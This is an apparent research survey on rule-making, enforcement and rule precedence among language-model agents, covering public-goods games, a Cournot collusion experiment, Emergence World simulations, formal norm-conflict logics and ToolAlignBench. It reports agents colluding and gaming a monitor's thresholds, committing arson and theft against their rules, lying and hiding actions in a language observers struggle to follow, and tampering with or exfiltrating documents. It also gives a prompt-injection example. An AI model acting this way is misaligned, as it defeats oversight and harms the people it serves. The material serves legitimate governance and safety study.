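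Paying the manager a salary led agents to offer one another more deals in private messages. Without a salary, only Claude and Qwen agents offered deals, at 20 and 12 per 100 decisions. With a salary, Claude's rate rose to 23.8 and Qwen's to 26.0, and three other models began making offers at lower rates. GPT-4o made none in either case. The software that sorted the messages defined deals loosely, so it counted offers such as "I'll contribute 10 tokens if you do the same", which have nothing to do with votes. Agents kept 18% of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could follow to the end.

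Elections almost never removed a manager. In groups running on one model, the first manager won all 27 later elections, and in mixed groups the manager changed in 4 of 48. The challengers usually split the opposing vote. Seyedin and colleagues see this as a failure of accountability. It might be, but voters in the mixed groups had little to complain about when nearly everyone was contributing. An election held after a period of bad management would test accountability better.

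All these figures are very uncertain. Each condition had two to five games, and the study reports no estimates of variation. Two of its experiments include what appears to be the same condition, with no manager and no messages. DeepSeek V3 cooperated 64% of the time in the first and 97% in the second, while Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 96% to 55.5%. With differences that large between apparent repeats, it is hard to trust smaller effects, such as the rise in Claude's broken promises from 0% to 2% when punishment became anonymous.

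### Model, prompt or game?

The results of the three studies seem to conflict. In the first, most conventional models chose groups with sanctions and contributed heavily. In the second, the Qwen models did slightly worse when punishment was possible. In the third, a manager helped some mixed groups. The choice of model clearly explains part of the difference, because every agent in the first study played the same game from the same kind of prompt, yet average contributions ranged from 5.4 to 18.7 tokens.

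How much a model contributes also depends on the game. Claude agents contributed 10 tokens on average when they couldn't communicate and all 20 when they could send public messages. Payoffs alone don't predict behaviour well. GPT-4o contributed more in the seven-agent game than in the five-agent game without messages, although each contributed token returned less to its contributor in the larger group.

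The evidence on prompts is mixed. Teo described the group as teammates in some games and as rivals in others, and found no overall effect, although larger models did contribute less among rivals. Seyedin and colleagues told their agents to maximise their own earnings, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues set no goal, which may explain some of the difference between their results. Punishment most likely failed in Teo's games because the contribution prompts didn't mention it. Nobody has run the same models through all three games with the prompts held constant, which would be needed to measure how much each cause matters.

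### Learning which institution counts

Punishers also need to agree on what deserves punishment, and the agents that punished generous contributors had no such agreement. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar and colleagues, 2024) is an early attempt to build this ability into language-model agents. It starts from Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast's theory that a group has a stable normative order when third parties, as well as victims, coordinate to enforce a public set of norms. In this theory, coordination requires an institution that classifies conduct as acceptable or unacceptable. Several institutions may compete for this role, and the proposed module helps an agent learn which one its group treats as authoritative.

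Suppose the scanner's coordinator counts a suspected fracture as urgent, but the clinicians' list doesn't. A new booking agent could watch which classification the others use when they refuse a request. If they consistently follow the coordinator, the new agent should too, because the others will sanction only breaches of the coordinator's rulings. The new agent learns whom the group obeys, but not whether the coordinator has the right to overrule the clinicians.

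### A market with a public rulebook

A designer can avoid the second-order problem by taking enforcement away from the agents. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested this in a simulated market with two firms and two products. Each firm is a language-model agent instructed to maximise long-run profit. The market is based on Augustin Cournot's 1838 model, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. The agents can't communicate, but they see past prices, quantities and profits.

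They can still collude by dividing the market. Lin and colleagues reported the demand and costs for an earlier version, in which the price of each product is 100 minus half its total output. Firm 1 makes product A for 40 per unit and product B for 50, and Firm 2 has the opposite costs. If each firm chooses its most profitable output given the other's, it makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, its most profitable output is 60 units at a price of 70. It then earns 1,800, and buyers get fewer units at a higher price.

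Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' condition for deterrence is Ostrom's, with the chance of a penalty written in:

pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the probability that collusion leads to a penalty, S is the expected loss from the penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the example, Δπ is about 356. A fine of 35% of the colluding firm's profit would take 630, which is enough if the probability of a penalty is at least 56%.

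The experiment had three conditions. In the ungoverned market, the prompt contained no rules on competition. In the "constitutional" market, the prompt included a fixed text that prohibited collusion, market division and restrictions on output. It also mentioned possible monitoring, but firms that ignored the text faced no consequences. The "institutional" market had a governance graph, which is a public, machine-readable rulebook that lists the legal states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them.

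| State | How a firm gets there | Consequence | Way back to Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Every firm starts here | None | |
| Warning | The monitoring program finds signs of collusion | A public notice, but no fine | The warning expires |
| Fined | The signs persist | The firm loses 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum fine of $200 | Sustained improvement, or a credit |
| Suspended | Coordination continues despite fines | The firm can't produce for a fixed period, for example five rounds | The suspension expires |
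| Credited | A fined firm spends a credit, which takes two clean rounds to earn | The fine drops by one level | The status expires after a short time |

Two programs run this scheme, and neither uses a language model. The Oracle looks for four signs in the public data: firms that change output in step, firms whose quantities stay unusually alike, products dominated by one firm, and firms that concentrate on one product. The Controller can make only the moves declared in the graph, and it records each one in a log that nobody can edit. A hash of the rulebook, like the one Agora uses for its protocol documents, identifies the version in force. Every round, each firm receives a notice with its own status, the other firm's status and advice on how to recover.

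The researchers scored each run against the non-colluding benchmark on how strongly each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product. They measured dominance by summing the squares of the firms' market shares, which gives 0.5 for an equal split and 1 for a monopoly. In the example above, dividing the market raises this sum from 0.54 to 1, an increase of 86%. Increases above 80% counted as severe collusion. Each condition had 90 runs, made up of three batches of five runs for each of six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

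| Outcome | Ungoverned | Constitutional | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average score (0 = none, 4 = severe) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The written prohibition made no reliable difference. It improved the average score for pairs of Grok agents from 3.20 to 2.40, but worsened it for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents from 2.93 to 3.60. The governance graph improved the average for all six pairings. If the graph had no effect, a result that consistent would arise by chance about 3% of the time, the lowest figure this test can give with six pairings.

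The firms often tested the rules even after they knew about the penalties. The Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and took action in 81 of the 90 runs. It suspended firms only 12 times and turned down 244 requests for suspension because the signs of coordination hadn't lasted long enough.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fines. Firms under the governance graph also received regular feedback, including advice to diversify across products, while firms under the constitution saw the same text every round. A fourth condition with the feedback but no fines would show how much of the improvement came from the feedback alone.

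The score also measures nearly the same things the Oracle monitors, so agents could improve it without competing harder. Suppose both firms in the example made 30 units of each product. Neither would specialise or dominate, so the score would show no collusion. But total output and prices would be the same as under a divided market, and each firm would earn 1,500, still more than the 1,444 from competing. The Oracle's check for unusually similar quantities might catch this. Average profits did fall by 16% compared with the ungoverned market, which suggests that firms lost collusive gains, although fines account for some of the fall. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to satisfy fixed thresholds.

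The firms had no part in writing or changing the rulebook, so the experiment supports outside enforcement but not self-government. The two could be combined if, for example, the booking agents voted on a penalty for false "urgent" labels and the hospitals had a program apply it. The program would need to tell which labels were false, and the evidence for that may be only in a patient's file, whereas every sign of collusion in the market was in the public data.

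### Emergence World

Agents may also behave differently after two weeks than in a short game. Most evaluations end within hours, so the company Emergence AI built *Emergence World* to run groups of agents continuously for weeks. The company's paper lists changes in behaviour over time and governance in different settings among the things that short evaluations miss.

In the first simulation, published in May 2026, five groups of ten agents each lived in their own copy of a virtual town for up to 15 days. They needed energy to survive and could earn it peacefully or steal it. They could also attack one another, set fire to buildings, and vote on proposals. Four groups ran on a single model and one mixed several. Huxiu's *Emergence AI发布Emergence World测试* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, gives these results:

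| Model | Runs | Recorded crimes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 0 | All ten agents survived |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 683 | The town lasted the full 15 days |
| GPT-5-mini | 1 | 2 | All dead by day 7, having run out of energy |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1 | 183 | All dead within 4 days |
| Mixed | 1 | Not given | Three agents survived |

Angelo (2026), in *Fortune*, likewise counts five simulations, so each comparison between models rests on one run per model. The ten agents in a town don't count as ten separate tests, because one theft or fire affects what everyone does next. If two models were equally fragile and each town had an even chance of collapsing, a single run of each would still end with one town surviving and the other collapsing half the time. In the naming game, groups running on the same model can settle on different conventions, and small accidents have far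 more opportunities to grow in a town. The gap between no crimes and 683 probably reflects a difference between the models, but ranking them would require repeated runs.

The crime counts also don't explain which towns survived. Gemini's town had about 46 crimes a day, about the same as Grok's, and survived. GPT-5-mini's agents broke few rules but died because they neglected their energy supply.

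Antena 3's *Un experiment șocant arată cum agenții AI se îndrăgostesc, incendiază orașe*, a Romanian news report, says the Claude agents wrote a long constitution and voted on laws. Huxiu counts 58 proposals and 332 votes, 98% of them in favour, which is fewer than six votes per proposal in a town of ten. The town had no recorded crimes, so the agents complied with their laws, but there were no offenders to test whether they would have enforced them. Their compliance may also have depended on which other agents they lived with. Origo's *Elszabadult az MI* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes some violent acts by Claude in the mixed town.

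Agents in Gemini's town more clearly broke a rule they had been given. Antena 3 reports that two agents told not to commit arson set fire to the town hall, a pier and an office tower after losing faith in the town's government. Emergence AI takes such behaviour as evidence that training and prompts can't reliably keep agents within limits, and recommends formally verified safeguards outside the model. The simulation is consistent with that view but didn't test any such safeguard. The Cournot experiment did test a simple external safeguard.

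The second simulation appeared on September 15, 2026. According to *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026), it ran for 16 days in seven identical worlds, each with different agents, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each comparison is therefore again based on one run. This time the company staged emergencies such as phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. Agents lied, stole and tried to hide what they were doing, and they developed a language that the human observers struggled to follow.

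In one scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent, the harshest sanction available. Rehm's fake notice had a similar effect on votes to remove a member of the fishery. By contrast, the Controller in the Cournot market could act only on evidence from public data, and it refused most requests for suspension. Agents that punish based on one another's messages have no comparable check unless someone adds one.

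## How can legal, organisational and task rules be put in a clear order?

An agent can't follow or enforce a rule until it knows whether another rule takes priority. The booking agents in the scanner example face this problem whenever they post a diagnosis on the shared board, because their own rule requires it but health-data law may forbid it. Lawyers have principles for resolving such conflicts, and computer scientists have turned those principles into procedures that software can run. These procedures work best when all the rules come from a single chain of authority.

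### Writing rules in a form that shows conflicts

Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, describe a norm by the agent that holds it, a behaviour, a context, and a verdict on the behaviour (obligatory, optional or impermissible). They also record when the agent stated it. Replacing the holder with the level of the rule's source gives a form with five parts:

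rule = (level, date, condition, modality, action).

Three rules from the scanner example would look like this, with invented dates and simplified wording:

| | Level | Date | Condition | Modality | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health-data law | Law | 2018 | Always | Forbidden | Disclose health data to another organisation |
| Logging rule | Hospital A | 2024 | Booking an urgent slot | Required | Log a reason |
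| Diagnosis rule | Task | 2026 | Requesting an urgent slot | Required | Post the diagnosis on the shared board |

Two rules conflict if a situation can arise where both apply and the agent can't comply with both. The law and the diagnosis rule conflict whenever a request is urgent. The logging rule conflicts with neither, because the agent can log its reason where only Hospital A can read it.

This test misses conflicts that involve permissions. If the diagnosis rule only permitted agents to post diagnoses, an agent could comply with both rules by posting nothing, yet the law would make the permission useless. *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective* (Braga, Haeulser and Santos, 2017) describes a remedy by H. Hamner Hill, who counts both doing the permitted act and not doing it as ways of using the permission. If either breaks another rule, the two rules conflict.

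A program also has to recognise when two differently worded actions overlap. Olson and colleagues distinguish rules about the same action, rules where one action is a special case of the other, and rules whose actions overlap only in part. For example, posting a diagnosis on the board is a special case of disclosing health data, so a program that compared only rules about the same action would miss a conflict between a rule on posting diagnoses and a rule on disclosing health data.

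### Three principles and two answers

Three principles, often known by their Latin names, settle many legal conflicts:

- The higher authority prevails (*lex superior*). *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (2012) gives the example of a federal law that prevails over a state law.
- The more specific rule prevails (*lex specialis*). Joyce (2020), in *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, borrows an example from Horty in which a rule against eating with your fingers gives way to a rule that you eat asparagus with them.
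- The later rule prevails (*lex posterior*), since lawmakers may change their minds.

Korean law orders conflicting rules by rank, date and specificity. According to *A Method for Detecting Legal Article Competition for Korean Criminal Law* (2024), an article in an Act of the national assembly prevails over a conflicting article in a decree. If two Acts conflict, the newer overrides the older and the specific overrides the general. The study's collection contains 79,615 articles from Acts alone, which form about 3.2 billion pairs, so even finding the conflicts is a large task.

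Applied to the scanner, the principles disagree:

| Principle | What it compares | Which rule prevails |
|---|---|---|
| Higher authority | A statute and a rule made by booking agents | The law |
| More specific rule | All health data and the diagnoses in urgent requests | The diagnosis rule |
| Later rule | 2018 and 2026 | The diagnosis rule |

This result would be common, because rules that agents write for a task will usually be newer and narrower than the law. If the three principles had equal weight, agents could escape a statute by writing a detailed rule of their own. Specificity and date are better reasons to prefer one rule over another when both have the same author. A legislature that adds a narrow exception presumably wants it to apply, but an exception written by someone else is no evidence of what the legislature wants.

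Brewka (1996), in *Well-Founded Semantics for Extended Logic Programs with Dynamic Preferences*, works through a case where two principles for ordering laws conflict. A creditor has possession of a ship but hasn't filed a financing statement, and she wants to know whether her claim on the ship is "perfected", which roughly means that it holds against other creditors. Possession is enough under the Uniform Commercial Code, a state law, but the Ship Mortgage Act, an older federal statute, requires the filing. The code prevails if later rules take precedence, while the federal act prevails if higher authority does. Brewka's program represents these principles as rules that can also conflict. With no ranking between them, they block each other and the program reaches no conclusion. Once somebody adds that authority outranks date, the program infers that the federal act prevails and therefore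 that the claim isn't perfected.

For the scanner, a natural ranking compares rules by authority first, then specificity, then date, and the law prevails under this ranking. Letting the agents choose the ranking through their own rules would be unwise. Brewka also considers two rules that each give priority to the other, and his program can't determine which should prevail. The same problem would arise with two agent-made rules that each gave themselves priority.

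Specificity is the most disputed of the three principles. Olson and colleagues call it a red herring because many of the cases where people use it involve no conflict between rules. For example, somebody told "you must cook on Monday" and "you cannot cook vegetables in the morning" can obey both by cooking something else. When rules do conflict, their calculus gives priority to the later one. An instruction to help cook vegetables creates an exception to an earlier ban on cooking them. If the ban comes later, it cancels the instruction completely, whereas a lawyer who ranked specificity above date would keep the instruction in force.

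The calculus suits one person who revises her wishes over time, but it would give the wrong answer for the scanner. The diagnosis rule came after the statute, so the calculus would treat the rule as an exception to the statute. Olson and colleagues consider only norms within a single system and leave merging norms from different people and institutions to later work.

Lawyers may also disagree about whether a specific rule replaces a general one or adds to it. Article 6 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, sets out general grounds for processing personal data, and Article 9 sets special conditions for sensitive data, including health data. *ContextLens* (2026) reports that some scholars require both articles to be satisfied, but its own method treats Article 9 as an exception that overrides Article 6. Under that method, the hospitals would have to meet only the conditions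 in Article 9 before their agents posted a diagnosis, rather than those in both articles.

### How a ranking of principles can produce a cycle

Even when everyone agrees on the order of the principles, they may not produce an order of rules. Suppose a scanner slot comes free on a Friday morning, an hour before it starts. Three invented rules tell Hospital A's agent whom to offer it to, and no patient fits more than one of them:

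| Rule | Source | Date | Condition | Offer the slot to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Hospital A's board | 2024 | A morning slot comes free | An inpatient |
| Y | Hospital A's radiology department, which answers to the board | 2025 | A slot comes free at short notice on a Friday | A child |
| Z | The regional ambulance service, which is independent of the hospital | 2026 | A slot comes free at short notice | A patient who arrived by ambulance |

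The agent compares authority first, then specificity, then date:

- X beats Y because the board outranks the department.
- Y beats Z because neither source outranks the other and Y's condition is narrower.
- Z beats X because it is later. Their sources are unranked, and neither condition is a special case of the other, since some morning slots come free weeks ahead and some short-notice slots are in the afternoon.

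Each rule beats one of the other two and loses to the other. An agent can still get an answer by comparing two rules and then testing the winner against the third, but the answer depends on which pair it compares first. Starting with X and Y gives the slot to the ambulance patient, starting with Y and Z gives it to the inpatient, and starting with Z and X gives it to the child. Two agents with identical rules and principles could therefore offer the slot to different patients, and anyone who controls the order of comparison can choose the result. Brewka's method doesn't resolve this, because it assumes that a program that ranks X above Y and Y above Z also ranks X above Z.

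Ranking the ambulance service would break the cycle. If it ranked above the hospital, Z would prevail, and if it ranked below the department, X would. But cycles can arise even among rules from one source. Suppose the board issues three conflicting rules. The oldest beats the newest because it is more specific. The middle one can't be compared with either on specificity, so date decides those conflicts. The newest therefore beats the middle one, and the middle one beats the oldest.

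Cycles arise because specificity can't compare every pair of rules. Designers could prevent them by ranking all the sources, giving every rule a different date and ignoring specificity, but each new general rule would then cancel all the older exceptions from the same source. It seems better to keep specificity, have software check for cycles before a rule takes effect, and ask a person to settle any it finds.

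Two rules can also have the same date. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) shows that when a court follows the highest court's most recent decisions, a case can remain undecided if two conflicting decisions count as simultaneous. Agents that pass several laws in one round could easily create such ties, but giving each law a serial number would prevent them.

### Validity and precedence

All of these comparisons assume that both rules are valid, meaning that each counts as a rule given the rules above it. Precedence determines which of two valid rules yields when an agent can't follow both.

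Suppose the hospitals have authorised their agents to make rules only about the order of bookings. A rule the agents make about disclosing diagnoses is then invalid, so nobody needs to weigh it against the law. If the hospitals have also let the agents decide what a request must contain, the rule may be valid, but the law may still override it in some cases.

A valid rule that yields to the law still applies wherever the law allows, for instance if patients have consented, and it would apply in full if the legislature repealed the restriction. Repeal wouldn't make an invalid rule valid, so the agents would have to pass it again with proper authority. The group would also have no basis for penalising an agent that had ignored the invalid rule.

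*Governing Governance* (King, 2016) finds that lawmakers are bound loosely in what their rules should contain but tightly in how and when they can enact them. For instance, a statute that violates a treaty may still be a statute, but a bill that never passed is not a statute. King represents enactment with what Searle calls constitutive rules, under which a vote counts as changing a rule.

One rule change can affect whether the next is valid. Suppose the three booking agents need a unanimous vote to pass a rule. In one session they vote unanimously to lower the threshold to two votes, then pass the diagnosis rule by two votes to one. The diagnosis rule is valid only if the new threshold took effect before the second vote, so the procedure has to state when changes take effect.

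### Institutions that check other institutions

King, Li and colleagues (2015), in *A Framework for Institutions Governing Institutions*, arrange institutions in tiers. Tier 0 is the agents and their actions. Tier 1 contains the rules that govern the agents, tier 2 governs which rules tier 1 may impose, and so on upwards. They write an obligation as obl(a, d), meaning that a must happen before d, and a prohibition as pro(a, d), meaning that a must not happen before d. In a tier-2 rule, a or d can itself be a tier-1 obligation. For example,

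pro(obl(give location, leave area), leave area)

prohibits a contract from obliging someone to give their location while they are in a certain area.

Their example concerns a contract to supply photographs of storm damage. The contract is tier 1. The photographer's own policy is tier 2, and the photographer will reject any contract that breaks it. Under the policy, the contract may require a photograph only after the photographer accepts a request, and it may not require the photographer's location in a sensitive place. The check runs as follows:

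1. The software receives a sequence of events: the client requests a photograph, the photographer enters a sensitive street, and the client asks for the photographer's location.
2. It works out which obligations the contract creates after each event.
3. It compares these obligations with the policy and finds two violations. The contract required the photograph before the photographer had accepted the request, and it required the location in a sensitive place.
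4. A learning program treats the violations as examples of what to avoid and searches for the smallest changes to the contract that would remove them. It suggests creating the first obligation only on acceptance and the second only outside sensitive places.

The same procedure can compare tier 2 with tier 3, which might be the policy of the photographer's employer. Instead of accepting a suggestion, designers can drop the offending rule, find another way to achieve its purpose, or keep the rule and bear the consequences.

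The diagnosis rule could go through the same check, with invented rules above it:

| Tier | Institution | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Health-data law | Hospital policy must prohibit any rule that requires disclosure without consent |
| 2 | Hospital A's policy | The agents' rules must not require an agent to disclose a diagnosis unless the patient has consented |
| 1 | The agents' rules | An agent that makes an urgent request must post the diagnosis before anyone allocates the slot |
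| 0 | The agents | They request, post and book |

Suppose Hospital A's agent makes an urgent request for a patient who hasn't consented. Tier 1 obliges the agent to post the diagnosis, and the software records a violation of tier 2. The smallest repair adds the condition that agents post diagnoses only with consent. That satisfies the policy, but the agents can no longer compare requests for patients who refuse. Posting an urgency score instead would serve the task better, but the search favours small changes and doesn't measure how useful a rule is, so somebody still has to choose among the repairs.

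If Hospital A had left out its prohibition, the diagnosis rule would have passed the tier-2 check. The failure would appear one tier higher, where the law requires a prohibition that the policy lacks. A rule is therefore safe only if every tier above it also passes. King and colleagues suggest repairing the highest failing tier first, though this depends on which tiers the designer can change.

A check on one sequence of events finds only the violations that those events trigger. The test runs in Rehm's fishery missed removals that would happen later for the same reason. King and colleagues can also check every possible sequence of events up to a set length.

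In earlier work by Boella and van der Torre, a permission from a higher authority overrides a contrary obligation from a lower one. Under King and colleagues' approach, a lower rule that fails a check stays in place until somebody revises it, so an agent that has to act before then still needs a rule of precedence.

### From abstract law to concrete rules

In the table above, all the tiers conveniently refer to disclosing diagnoses. Real laws use broader terms. King connects the levels with further constitutive rules, which state when a concrete fact counts as an abstract one. The scanner would need at least three:

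- A diagnosis counts as health data.
- A post on the shared board counts as disclosure to everyone who can read it.
- Hospital B counts as another organisation if it isn't treating the patient.

The first is hardly controversial, but lawyers could argue over the third. If Hospital B gives up a slot and its own staff scan the patient, the hospital may be treating the patient. The outcome of the check depends on how someone has answered such questions in advance.

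King's framework explains a failed check by finding the smallest additions, deletions or changes to these rules that would restore compliance. If the search could edit every classification, it could delete the statement that a post counts as disclosure. The diagnosis rule would then pass the check, although the other hospitals could still read just as much. The hospitals or their lawyers should therefore set the classifications themselves and let the search change only the agents' own rules.

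Designers also translate laws into tasks. *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (2025) proposes drawing norms from specialist knowledge, ethical frameworks and project policies. In one example, after an agent writes the code for a task, a second agent must test it for privacy leaks. Checking that the test took place is easy, but code can pass it and still break privacy law, for instance by collecting data that the project doesn't need. Each concrete rule should therefore link to the abstract rule behind it, so that agents or people can tell when following the concrete rule no longer satisfies the abstract one.

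### Logic for rules that can yield

Software also needs a way to reason with conflicting rules, and the traditional logic of obligation is poorly suited to this. It doesn't allow an act to be both required and forbidden. It also has trouble with rules about what to do after a breach. Braga and colleagues illustrate this with a contract net in which one agent fails to bid. A version for the scanner, where O means "it is obligatory that", would be:

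1. O(p): diagnoses stay off the board.
2. O(p → q): if they stay off it, the agent sends no deletion notice.
3. ¬p → O(¬q): if a diagnosis has appeared, the agent sends one.
4. ¬p: a diagnosis has appeared.

Lines 1 and 2 give O(q), so the agent must not send a notice. Lines 3 and 4 give O(¬q), so it must send one. Each of the four statements is reasonable, but together they produce a contradiction. Braga and colleagues avoid it by representing each norm as a situation in which agents uphold it, rather than as a statement that is true or false. They then arrange these situations in an order of precedence.

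Another approach, defeasible logic, lets a stronger rule defeat a weaker one. If one rule requires an act and another forbids it, no conclusion follows until the two are ranked, and then the stronger rule applies. *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* explains that legal principles supply this ranking case by case. *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (2024), a review of methods for checking business procedures against the law, found only two studies that took the timing of laws into account.

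In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) use defeasible rules to control what an agent does. In their example, Karli says that nobody may share her medical records, and later that the agent may tell her husband about her prescriptions. The agent checks whether Karli's current norms permit a plan before carrying it out. If she hasn't mentioned an action, the result depends on a default that the designers choose. Olson and colleagues consider it more reasonable to forbid actions by default when they involve sensitive information, and to permit simple acts such as walking by default.

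Their system treats a required action as merely permitted. If Karli says the agent must tell her children about her health, it may do so, but the instruction doesn't make it act. A similar guard could stop Hospital A's agent from posting a diagnosis but wouldn't make the agent log a reason for an urgent booking.

### Choosing a compatible set of rules

Defeasible logic settles conflicts as they arise. Joyce instead selects a compatible set of rules in advance, so that the agent doesn't have to reason about conflicts while it works. The method draws a graph in which each point is a rule and each line joins two rules that conflict. It then colours the points so that no line joins two of the same colour, which means that rules of one colour never conflict. Each colour c receives the score

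h(c) = number of conflicts that rules of colour c win,

and the method adopts the colour with the highest score. Any of the three principles can decide who wins a conflict. As printed, however, the formula for the later-rule principle counts a win for the earlier rule, so a programmer who copied it would get the opposite of what the principle requires.

A refinement called curtailment keeps the weaker rule in a conflict but suspends it wherever the stronger one applies. If one rule requires an agent to work from 9:00 to 17:00 and a stronger one allows a lunch break from 12:00 to 13:00, the first rule still applies outside the break.

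Joyce tested the basic versions on random sets of 16 rules with an arbitrary ranking. As the number of conflicts rose, fewer rules survived. When all 16 conflicted with one another, only the highest-ranked rule was left. Joyce counted the surviving rules and the conflicts they won, so the tests don't show whether the method protects the most important rules.

Six invented rules for the scanner show how legal, organisational and task rules can conflict. The health-data law conflicts with the diagnosis rule. Hospital A's policy forbids agents to move bookings without a clinician's approval, which conflicts with three task rules that tell agents to move bookings automatically. In all four conflicts, the rule from the higher authority should win.

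| | One colour | The other colour | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First valid colouring | Law and hospital policy: 4 wins | Diagnosis rule and three task rules: 0 wins | Law and hospital policy |
| Second valid colouring | Diagnosis rule and hospital policy: 3 wins | Law and three task rules: 1 win | Diagnosis rule and hospital policy |

The colouring algorithm that Joyce uses can produce either result, depending on how it breaks a tie. In the second case, the method drops the law because the diagnosis rule shares a colour with a policy that wins three minor conflicts. Curtailment would make this worse in a way, because the law would seem to remain in force but would yield to the diagnosis rule. A designer could prevent this by first removing every rule that fails a check against the law, then colouring the rest. The method would also fail on the cycle of rules X, Y and Z, since each rule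 would get its own colour and win one conflict.

Few current agents use methods like these. According to *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025), most agentic systems lack explicit mechanisms for resolving conflicts, and most treat agents as self-contained, with no explicit institutional constraints. If an agent receives its rules only as text in a prompt, it takes experiments to find out whether it follows their order of priority.

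### Rules made by agents of several organisations

The tier table placed the diagnosis rule under Hospital A's policy, but agents from Hospitals A, B and C made the rule, so it belongs equally under all three hospitals' policies. The formal work largely does not address this problem. Hill calls a conflict between separate systems of norms "competition", and Braga and colleagues leave out such conflicts to concentrate on those within one system. King and colleagues leave cases with several institutions on one tier to future research.

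The hospitals could place the joint rule under all three policies. It would then bind the whole group only if every policy allowed it. Suppose A and C allow their agents to post diagnoses with consent, and B forbids it entirely. The rule could still bind A's and C's agents, but not B's. If A's policy required every urgent request its agent receives to include a diagnosis, and B's policy forbade its agent to supply one, no shared rule could satisfy both.

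Alternatively, the hospitals could treat the rule as a contract. King and colleagues model a contract as an institution that must comply with a party's policy, and the hospitals could run the same check against their three policies before they agree. The rule would then be a promise from each hospital to the other two, so Hospital B couldn't escape it just by issuing a new internal policy, as it could with an ordinary task rule. But the agents can make such a promise only if their hospitals have authorised them to.

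A joint scanner committee would put a single body above the agents' rules. The hospitals would have to state whether the committee outranks their own policies on scanner matters. If they did not, the committee would be in the same position as the ambulance service in the earlier example, and cycles could return.

Until the hospitals choose one of these arrangements, the safest default is to place the rule under all three policies, because an agent then never gains authority that its own hospital hasn't given it. However, one cautious hospital can then block a rule that would help the other two.

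The software's design may determine which rules take priority before anyone has discussed their order. Boer and Sileno point out that the design of an agent system distributes duties, practical powers and opportunities to contest decisions, and that this distribution may only partly match the surrounding legal and organisational framework. If the shared board rejects every urgent request that lacks a diagnosis, the diagnosis rule overrides all three hospitals' policies in practice, whatever its formal rank. If the board instead accepted an entry such as "withheld under hospital policy", each agent could follow its own hospital's rules and still make an urgent request.

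## Do language-model agents follow an order of priority when rules conflict?

Since most agents have no separate mechanism for resolving conflicts between rules, developers train the model to put some instructions ahead of others. Researchers have tested the resulting models on conflicts between two instructions, on a dozen ranked instructions at once, and on real laws.

### Ranking instructions by who gives them

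A language model receives its input as a series of messages labelled by role. The system message comes from whoever deploys the agent, user messages come from the person it serves, and tool results contain whatever a search, a calendar or a web page returned. In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by these roles. A system message outranks a user message, which outranks a tool result (Zhang, Li and colleagues, *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, 2026). The main purpose is security. If a web page contains the hidden sentence "forward all emails to this address", the agent should treat it as information, not as an order.

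OpenAI uses a longer ranking in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. Zhang and colleagues list five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, rules at the root and system levels are hard limits that neither users nor the developers who build on the model can override. Guidelines are defaults and rank below the user. For example, a user can override a default against abuse by asking the model to make fun of them, but cannot override the hard limit on helping to make a bomb.

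OpenAI often revises the Model Spec, so the levels may change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes on August 18, 2026, including guidance on false premises and on relationships with teenagers, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* list another update on October 29. The document describes intended behaviour, which a model may not match. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call it a "north star" and present tests of how well OpenAI's models follow it.

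A ranking of speakers differs from a ranking of laws, policies and task rules. Suppose Hospital A's agent runs on a model trained with the basic hierarchy, and the three scanner rules reach it in different ways:

| Rule | Rank by legal source | How it reaches the agent | Rank by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-data law | Highest | The agent looks up the statute in a database | Lowest (tool result) |
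| Logging rule | Middle | Hospital A's system message | Highest |
| Diagnosis rule | Lowest | A booking clerk tells the agent to follow the board's rules | Middle (user) |

The clerk's instruction now outranks the statute. Hospital A could copy the law into its system message, but the law and the logging rule would then have the same rank, because the hierarchy doesn't rank instructions within one type of message. Rules that agents pass by vote have no obvious place in the hierarchy either. Messages from the other hospitals' agents would probably reach A's agent as tool results, so even a unanimous vote would have no authority unless Hospital A gave it some.

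*ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) tested a conflict that ranking rules by speaker doesn't fully settle. The agents had to summarise confidential company documents and write an internal log. Half of the 128 scenarios contained evidence of wrongdoing, such as the distribution of expired medicine. Under a ranking by speaker, the company's instruction prevails and the agent should only write the log, although a duty to report the danger could come first if rules are ranked by legal source.

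The models handled this very differently. Keluskar and colleagues counted a run as misaligned if the agent exported, altered or deleted documents or wrote to outsiders such as regulators. GPT-5-mini was misaligned in 0.3% of its runs, and the open model Mistral Small 24B in 47.7%. Across all twelve models, agents contacted outsiders in 13.0% of runs with evidence of wrongdoing and 2.8% of runs without it, so they were partly reacting to what they read. They also tampered with files in 9.9% of the runs without such evidence, which moral concern can't explain.

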